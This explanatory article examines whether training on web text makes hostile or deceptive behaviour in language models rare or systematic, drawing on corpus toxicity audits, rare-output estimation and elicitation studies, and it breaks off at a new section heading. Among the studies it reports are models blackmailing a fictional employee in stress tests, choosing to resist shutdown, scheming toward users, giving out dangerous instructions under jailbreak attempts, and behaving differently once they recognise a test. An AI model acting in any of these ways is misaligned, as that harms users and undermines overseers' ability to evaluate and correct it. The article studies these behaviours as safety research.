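# Does training on broad web text make disturbing behaviour in language models rare or systematic?

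## What is the argument that web text makes models disturbing?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Developers build the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. During pretraining, which comes first and takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns this general predictor into an assistant that usually answers questions helpfully and politely. Occasionally, though, an assistant threatens a user or announces a plan to seize power without being asked to. "Disturbing behaviour" here means hostile, threatening, hateful, deceptive or bizarre output that the user did not request.

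Researchers and commentators disagree about what causes disturbing behaviour in language models. Web text includes abuse, extremist tracts, horror fiction and many stories about murderous machines, and some writers conclude that any model trained on it will have built-in hostility. Others think the known cases are rare accidents with other causes. The disagreement matters in practice because developers choose the pretraining text, and changing it is worthwhile only if that text causes the behaviour.

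### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emoji. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

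P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "scarf" a probability of 0.05 after "Thank you for the lovely", and a full stop a probability of 0.4 after "scarf". The chance of that ending is then 0.05 × 0.4, or one in fifty.

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The error is about 1.6 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, and about 6.9 if it gave 0.001. This measure doesn't depend on whether the text is kind or true. On a page of insults, predicting insults gives a lower error than predicting courtesy, so training moves the weights towards predicting insults.

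The program produces text by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand will turn up about once in ten thousand attempts.

### What "the entire internet" leaves out

In a 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the firm AE Studio described models as "fed the entire internet, from Shakespeare to terrorist manifestos", a line Al-Sibai quotes in *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*. The range is about right, but models are not trained on the entire internet. People select the training data, which matters to anyone who wants to blame that data for a model's behaviour.

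Most developers who disclose their sources start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has collected since 2008. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the people who run it. Its main engineer called the idea that it contains the whole web "absolutely not true". The crawler takes only some pages from each site and favours sites with many direct and indirect links from elsewhere. Facebook and the *New York Times* block it, and most of the text is in English. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech. Its director reasoned that a researcher measuring hate speech in some country would need the material, so whoever uses the archive should do the cleaning.

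The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the data for its Olmo 3 family of models, so readers can see how much cleaning web text goes through. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, gave extra weight to science and software, and ended with 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty of those they started with. These pages supply 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix; academic papers and computer code make up most of the rest. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes another public corpus, which contains 15 trillion tokens drawn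 from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

Most of what was removed to leave one part in eighty was duplicates, junk and foreign-language text. None of the steps just listed tests for hostility itself. The quality score favours pages that resemble explanations and chatbot conversations, so it probably removes some forum abuse, but a fluent extremist essay might pass. Baack similarly complains that the filters behind the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl mainly target pornography, sometimes with crude keyword lists that also delete harmless pages from gay and transgender communities, and leave in a good deal of other harmful text.

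### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has gone through pretraining and nothing else, has no settled manner. Given the opening of a letter, "Dear Grandma, thank you so much for the", it will probably write something about a scarf, the weather and a visit at Easter. If the same model is given a forum thread in which three posters have been trading insults over a football result, and the text stops at the name of a fourth, the likely continuation is another insult, quite possibly a vile one. The weights and the procedure are the same in both cases, and only the preceding text differs.

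Shanahan and colleagues argue that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". They grant that a base model can produce disagreeable characters, because it learned from text that records both good and bad human behaviour, but they deny that such a character reveals an agenda of the model's own.

Researchers call these characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one persona if their values stay the same. Working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so pretraining favours models that can imitate many speakers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start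 of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model had David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, it needed some representation of ambition and petty betrayal.

The easiest way to get an assistant out of a base model is to place a hidden passage before the user's first message, describing a conversation with a helpful AI and perhaps including samples of it. The most probable continuation is then a helpful reply. Chatbots still use hidden instructions like this, called system prompts. Post-training goes further and changes the model's weights. For Olmo 3, it consisted of training on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. Post-training took about nine days for the main 32-billion-parameter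 model, compared with about 47 for the preceding stages. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that the resulting model still predicts what characters would say, but now heavily favours one of them, the Assistant.

### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the case for blaming web text can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The web contains a great deal of hostile and bizarre text, and filtering leaves much of it in the training data.
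2. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of that text, so the model becomes able to write it.
3. Post-training changes what the model usually produces without erasing the rest.
4. Therefore disturbing behaviour is a standing feature of such models, and not a series of accidents.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the concern that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant's values come from whatever those fragments held, and it may value things that nobody intended. This would be a problem even if the model contained no malicious character.

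There is some direct evidence that pretraining forms character traits and that post-training leaves them in place. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can push the activity along this direction to make the trait stronger or weaker in the model's writing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions exist within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and remain largely effective for steering the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed "without erasing the pretraining-formed direction". The study covered four traits, and the survival of these directions doesn't show how often the traits appear in the output, since a model needs some representation of cruelty even to follow the plot of a novel or to recognise a cruel request and refuse it.

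Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening words of its private reasoning, which said roughly that it should not reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that makes paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI catastrophe, and Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. The web is the obvious source. But the researchers started the sentence, so both those who think disturbing behaviour is systematic and those who think it is rare can cite the example.

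### The monster with the mask

The popular image of this argument is a cartoon of a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed creature from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. In Lovecraft's story, shoggoths are bred as servants and turn on their makers. On December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted two drawings of one. The first showed the bare creature, labelled "GPT-3" after an OpenAI model of the time. In the second, it held up a small smiley-face mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings. The drawings answered a post, preserved in Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, which said that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and so modified it to be understandable. A February 2023 version, reproduced in Lambert's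 *What's With the Shoggoths?*, labels the parts by training stage: the body is pretraining, a small human face is training on example conversations, and the smiley is RLHF.

@TetraspaceWest, who drew the cartoon, meant less by it than many later users have. In a *New York Times* article excerpted in O'Toole's *Meme in AI* (2024), @TetraspaceWest explained that the comparison did not necessarily imply that the model was evil or sentient, only that it might be unknowable. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interpreted the mask as a character. He argued that "GPT can only simulate", and that raters who punish bad characters get a model that simulates a good one. Another writer, whom Lambert cites, asked why there should be a real face under the mask rather than only more masks.

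The shoggoth drawing can stand for a crowd of learned characters or for a single alien agent with goals of its own. Marks and colleagues reserve "masked shoggoth" for the alien agent and contrast it with an "operating system" view, in which the network runs characters much as a computer runs programs and has no goals of its own. The argument from web text requires only the crowd of characters, and it fits the alien agent rather badly, since what a model could learn from the web is human malice and film robots. If web text is the cause, disturbing behaviour should look familiar, and Marks and colleagues expect it to show "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment".

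### The rival view, and what could decide between them

Someone who thinks disturbing behaviour is rare can accept nearly everything above, including that the model could write the vile forum post, because in ordinary use nobody gives it the vile forum thread to continue. On this view, each notorious case needs a special explanation. One possibility is that a long or peculiar conversation led the assistant to take on another role, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest for the threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Another is that developers introduced a fault after pretraining.

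The text that models produce without the assistant persona gives this view some support. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats but left out the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with the technical metadata of a programming notebook. Another Claude model, given only an unfilled template field as a message, replied with lines of Python. Most text is dull, and much of what models produce without the persona seems to be dull too. However, these are a few examples that the researchers selected, so they cannot establish how often models respond this way.

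The claim about the data is the easiest to check, because anyone can count hostile documents in an open corpus. It would be false if audits found almost none in the filtered text, as opposed to the raw crawl. The audits Baack cites make that unlikely for older datasets, but for corpora as heavily selected as Olmo 3's, the amount has to be measured.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text it is trained on, so a model trained on web text that includes hostile passages almost inevitably learns to predict hostile text. This learning may or may not cause an assistant's bad behaviour. A good test would be to pretrain two models, one without the hostile text, and give both the same post-training. If they misbehaved equally often, the hostile text would not be the cause.

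Evidence against the idea that post-training leaves the rest of the model intact would include changes well beyond the assistant's own replies, and hostile personas that neither clever prompts nor further training could bring back. There are signs of the first. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. Post-training had evidently changed more than the assistant character, though a changed preference does not show that the older material has gone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats how reliably a model stays in character as an open question.

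The conclusion is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it moves from what a model can produce to what it does produce. Low rates in ordinary use, together with separate and avoidable causes for the known incidents, would be strong evidence against it. But a low rate can still mean many incidents. If an assistant had a one in ten million chance of answering an everyday question with a threat, almost no user would ever see one, yet a service answering a billion such questions a day would issue about a hundred threats daily.

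## What would make a behaviour rare, and what would make it systematic?

A behaviour can be both rare and systematic. If a model produces a hundred threats a day among a billion answers, the rate is one in ten million, but the threats will continue until the developer changes something. The two sides of the dispute can both be right, because one is describing how often the threats occur and the other whether they will persist.

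People call a behaviour "systematic" in three different senses. They may mean that it appears in a large share of all the model's outputs, that it recurs whenever a particular situation does, or that it comes from a stable internal tendency, which would also appear in new situations. Showing that a behaviour is systematic in one sense doesn't settle whether it is systematic in the others.

### Reliability and disposition

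Google's open model Gemma shows how a behaviour can be reliable in one context and hard to find elsewhere. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models questions and puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Another model graded each reply for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10. With eight turns of rejection, over 70% of runs with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached 5 or more, a level at which replies include lines such as "Why is my brain struggling?" Fewer than 1% of runs did so with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score was only 1.5 on the first turn, so a test of first replies would have found very little. Few users reject eight answers in a row to an impossible puzzle, so such replies may well be a tiny share of all Gemma's outputs.

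A disposition is harder to identify, since a thing can have one without ever showing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, calling something soluble means, roughly, that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Fragility, the example in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, works the same way. A glass that would break when struck is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, a model could be disposed to threaten people even if its frequency of threats is zero, because nobody has yet supplied the trigger.

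This definition is too broad for language models. Any model might print a threat if a user pasted one in and asked for a copy, and nobody would call that hostility. A hostile disposition should persist across changes of wording and predict what the model does outside the original test. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They treat a tendency as a hidden quantity, estimate it from many tasks, and check whether the estimate predicts behaviour on tasks they held back. The estimates did predict behaviour in models that they had deliberately pushed towards or away from four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. None of the four traits is hostile, so whether hostility also behaves like a trait remains open.

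A formula that *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adapts from personality psychology helps to keep the questions apart:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Behaviour Y is the sum of a stable level τ, a response s(X) to the situation X, and noise ε. A tendency that carries over between situations belongs in τ, a narrow trigger in s(X), and a one-off output in ε. How often a behaviour occurs depends on all three terms and on how often each situation comes up. Even in people, the stable part is modest. In a collection of Reddit posts that the paper cites, 72 to 74% of the variation in personality measures occurred within individuals, although some of that was measurement noise. A model that misbehaves only in some settings could therefore still have a stable disposition to misbehave.

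According to the argument from web text, models have a standing disposition towards disturbing behaviour. This could be true even if the behaviour were rare. A high frequency would not prove it, because a fault that developers introduced during post-training could make the behaviour just as common.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of threatening the user on every prompt, while model B always threatens the user on 0.1% of prompts and never does on the rest. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random and tries each one once, either model will produce about ten threats, so the tester can't use the counts to tell the models apart.

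The difference appears when the tester runs each prompt 100 times. Model A then produces about 1,000 threats spread over about 950 prompts, nearly all of which produce only one. Model B also produces about 1,000, but they come from about ten prompts that produce 100 each.

With model B, an investigator can look for what the ten prompts have in common, perhaps a phrase or a long quarrel, and the developer can block such prompts or retrain the model on them. Asking again won't help, because the same prompt will produce another threat. Model A has no trigger to find, so blocking prompts won't help. A program that checks each answer and generates a new one if it finds a threat will help, since the chance of two threats in a row is one in a million.

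Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual random sampling, it complied harmfully at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Every request was for harmful content, so the experiment measures failures to refuse and provides little evidence about unprompted hostility. But it does show that one safe answer to a prompt is weak evidence about the next thousand. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

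### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model threatens users once in a million outputs and a developer tests it on 10,000 queries. The chance of seeing no threats at all is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

So the test comes back clean 99% of the time. The same model will produce about 1,000 threats in a billion outputs.

If a behaviour never appears in n random trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 trials, that limit is three in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 cases in a billion outputs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without the behaviour, and every answer has to be graded.

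Below that level, a plain count gives almost no information. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that counting cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the sample contains no cases either way. A service with a billion outputs a day would produce a case about every ten days at the first probability and about every 270 million years at the second.

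The expected number of cases also differs from the chance of at least one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the expected count is one, but the chance of seeing any case is about 63%, because some runs have none and others have more than one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the two quantities as equal, which is a good approximation only when the expected count is far below one.

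Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small probabilities from fewer answers than ordinary sampling would need. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more readily, collect its answers, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is fifty times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for one fiftieth. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

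### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of a few hundred queries to try to predict what will happen over many more. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour when the model answers it once. In the example above, this probability is 0.001 for every prompt given to model A, and either 0 or 1 for each prompt given to model B.

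From these probabilities, p₁ to pₙ for n queries, they define several measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the largest of them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5, so it counts the prompts on which the behaviour is reliable. Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers every query once:

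1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is negligible. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of at least one incident is 63%. The aggregate risk is the same if one query has a 63% chance of eliciting it and the other 99,999 have none.

To forecast the worst query, the method gives each one a score:

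ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A forecaster can therefore extend a line of scores as far as needed and always convert the result back into a valid probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory implies that, for many kinds of data, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, those ten run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

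The worst of n queries should sit roughly where a share of 1/n scores higher. Setting S to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The solution printed in the paper has log n − b in the bracket, which appears to be a slip because it does not follow from the previous line.

Suppose the elicitation probability at the top 1% of queries is one in a million, and at the top 0.1% it is one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −log p by 1.5:

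| Top share of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

With its sign corrected, the formula predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test exceeded a small fraction of that rate. With the sign as printed, the formula would give over 99%. It would also give about 99% for the top 1% of queries, where the measured value was one in a million, so the printed sign must be wrong.

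The main test of accuracy involved attempts to extract dangerous instructions from Claude models. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the forecasts outside that range were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

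A second experiment comes closer to disturbing behaviour. The researchers wrote about 100,000 sets of hidden instructions for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and education. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions, such as whether to accept a temporary shutdown for updates or resist it. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful.

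These results support modest extrapolation. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so a different random test set could change its slope considerably. The forecasts cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which fails if people deliberately change their prompts or start using a model for something new. To save computing, most of the dangerous-instruction tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model could give the same information in other words. A model's choice between options A and B may not match what it does in an open conversation. Even a perfect forecast would describe only how often and how reliably a behaviour occurs over one collection of prompts, not whether a disposition produces it.

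### Screenshots, stress tests and random samples

Most people know about disturbing model behaviour from screenshots. The number of screenshots depends on how often the behaviour occurs and on what fraction of the people who see it post it. Suppose a dull fault occurs once in 1,000 outputs, and one in 100,000 people who see it post it. Suppose also that a shocking threat occurs once in ten million outputs, and one in ten people who see it post it. A billion outputs would yield about ten posts of each, though the dull fault is 10,000 times as common.

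In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered 183,420 posts on X containing transcripts or screenshots. They identified 698 incidents, from October 2025 to March 2026, in which an AI system had schemed or done something related, such as lying to a user. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because the search terms selected posts about such behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, but people were also using more AI agents and may have become more willing to report incidents. A genuine transcript shows that the behaviour happened at least once, but the researchers accept that transcripts alone cannot show whether an incident reflects "a systematic propensity or an isolated edge case".

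Anecdotes can also leave out the circumstances that explain them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recall a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. The paper compares such stories with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when the chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

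In a stress test, researchers build a situation that makes misbehaviour likely, as in the experiments where models blackmailed a fictional employee. A high rate of misbehaviour is evidence that the model misbehaves reliably in that situation, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs overall unless we also know how often the situation arises. Summerfield and colleagues also object that some scenarios closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limitation in automated searches for prompts that make a model fail, which don't measure how likely those prompts are. These searches can find failures too unusual to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

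Choosing scenarios because they produced misbehaviour can also inflate the measured rate. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 1% in all of them. About 96 scenarios will show it at least once by chance. If the researcher keeps only those and calculates the rate from the same runs, it will be over 10%. Fresh runs of those scenarios would give about 1%. *Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes precautions against this kind of circular analysis. It also compares how much different features of a situation raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour, and puts less weight on the rate itself. This comparison is a better way to study disposition, because a contrived scenario can inflate every rate and still show which changes matter.

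To estimate frequency, researchers need a random sample of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They compared this with a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by at least half, predictions from the random sample were right about whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is hardly better than chance. Another problem with conventional tests is that the model being tested may recognise them and behave differently. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from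 conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real ones.

Random samples can also miss failures. This one left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them. One fault was 21 times as common after release as the simulation had predicted. The researchers suspect this was mainly because the system that generated the simulated replies differed from the one that serves real users. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set their detection threshold at about 0.003% of conversations, so a behaviour could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations and still fall below it. About 90% of the time, a random sample of a million conversations would contain no example of a failure that occurs once in ten million.

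## How much toxic text is in the training data, and how much comes out?

The argument from web text starts with the claim that hostile writing is common in the training data. Researchers have measured how often it appears in several corpora and how often models produce it. Most of these measurements rely on a toxicity score, an automatic estimate of how likely readers are to find a text abusive. The score picks up insults, slurs and crude threats. A politely worded plan to seize power would get a low score, so these measurements cover only part of disturbing behaviour.

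### Audits of web text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored two collections of about eight million web pages each for toxicity. One was WebText, which OpenAI built from links on Reddit to train GPT-2, and the other was OpenWebText, a public imitation. The paper used Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Pages scoring 0.5 or more made up 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText, although OpenAI had blocked links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. WebText still had at least 40,000 pages that users had shared on The_Donald, a forum Reddit had quarantined.

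Later audits used different tools and definitions. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the Gopher model, reports Perspective scores for short passages of its training text. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used a hate-speech classifier called HateBERT. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) covers C4, a version of Common Crawl that leaves out every page containing a blocklisted word. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm.

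| Corpus | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Pages, Perspective 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| WebText | Pages, Perspective 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| BooksCorpus (novels, used for GPT-1) | Sentences, Perspective 0.5 or more | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl, 2020 | Pages, three hate-speech detectors | 4.0–6.4% |
| Gopher's training text | Passages of up to 100 tokens, Perspective above 0.5 | 0.8% |
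| Llama 2's English training text | Documents, HateBERT 0.5 or more | 0.2% |
| C4 | Matches with a list of toxic terms | 0.01% |
| C4 | Pages with at least one sentence that a classifier flags | 5.75% |
| Common Crawl | Pages, GPT-4o, five harms | 4.1% |
| C4 | Pages, GPT-4o, five harms | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Pages, GPT-4o, five harms | 3.9% |

The three figures for C4 run from 0.01% to 5.75%, so the estimate depends at least as much on the method as on the corpus. The word list matched almost nothing because C4's makers had already deleted pages using a similar list. The highest figure comes from a rule that counts a whole page as toxic if even one sentence is flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, this rule will flag about 5% of harmless fifty-sentence pages.

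The measured share of toxic pages depends just as much on the threshold. Luccioni and Viviano found at least one term from a list of hateful expressions on 17.8% of pages, three or more on 6.4%, and ten or more on 1.2%. Their three detectors gave similar totals but flagged different pages. The word list caught racial slurs, while another detector also caught debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages flagged by the third were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

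The audits also indicate that ordinary quality filters remove much more pornography than hatred. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages by how well a language model trained on high-quality text could predict them, a common test of quality. Keeping only the best-predicted third cut the share of pages with three or more sexual terms from 1.4% to 0.4%, but the share with three or more hateful terms fell only from 6.4% to 6.2%. Mendu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.9% of FineWeb, while hate and violence made up 0.2% and 0.3%.

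A small share of a modern corpus is still a lot of text. Llama 2's documents appear to be 0.2% toxic. At that rate, Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents would include about six million toxic ones. The first premise of the argument holds if "a great deal" means a large number of documents rather than a large proportion.

### What the classifiers get wrong

When toxic pages are rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of a million pages are toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless pages. It will flag 16,000 toxic pages and 19,600 harmless ones. Over half of the flagged pages will be harmless, and the measured toxic share will be 3.6% instead of 2%.

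Studies that Gehman and colleagues cite found that detectors overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". One reason is that the detectors rely heavily on particular words. In Gehman and colleagues' own data, Perspective scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, with correlations of 0.16 for the sentence openings used as prompts and 0.12 to 0.15 for text that models wrote without a prompt. These correlations are weak, and by themselves they can't show whether the higher scores are false alarms or reflect real differences between texts. But a developer who deleted everything above a threshold score could easily delete a disproportionate amount of Black authors' writing.

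Classifiers also miss toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages and compared the tools' labels with theirs. Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages, partly because Google did not build it to detect misinformation or advice on crime. GPT-4o caught 79%, using instructions the researchers had refined for it. Gemma 2, an open Google model, caught 23% with the same instructions, so an audit with Gemma would have made the web look much less toxic.

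Comparing a corpus with a model's output is more reliable if the same classifier scores both, since some, but not all, of its errors will cancel. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers checked the Perspective classifier's scores by hand and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2.

### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

To measure toxic output, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText and used the first half of each, about twelve tokens on average, as a prompt. They had five models continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and scored the continuations with Perspective. None of the models had been post-trained as an assistant.

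They report two results for each set of prompts. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. They also ran the models with no prompt except the marker that starts a new text.

For GPT-2, the results were as follows. The last column is a conversion to the rate per continuation.

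| Prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Implied rate per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% | 1.6% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% | at least 2.6% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% | at least 8.1% |

The other models gave similar results, with at least one toxic continuation for 44 to 60% of non-toxic prompts and 82 to 90% of toxic ones. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its figures fell within the same ranges, at 50% and 87%.

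The 48% is based on the worst of 25 continuations, so it reflects rare bad outputs, though people often cite it as if GPT-2 were abusive half the time. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.8, the experiment records 0.8, although the average is 0.08. The maximum also rises with the number of texts generated, even though the model stays the same. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, and most of the models passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

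If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, which gives

p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

So the 48% is compatible with 2.6% of continuations being toxic. The true rate would be higher if the toxic texts were concentrated on certain prompts, as with model B in the earlier example. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured the rate directly by generating one continuation per prompt with the same small GPT-2, and 4.2% were toxic. They describe the prompts as non-toxic but took them from the dataset by position, which would normally include some toxic ones.

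Even these lower rates overstate what ordinary text would produce, because the researchers oversampled toxic sentences, which are rare on the web. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more. Only about 22,000 of the resulting prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts are the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. A model that crudely completes one of these, such as "So if you grab a woman by the", is doing roughly what the original author did.

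### What raises the rate

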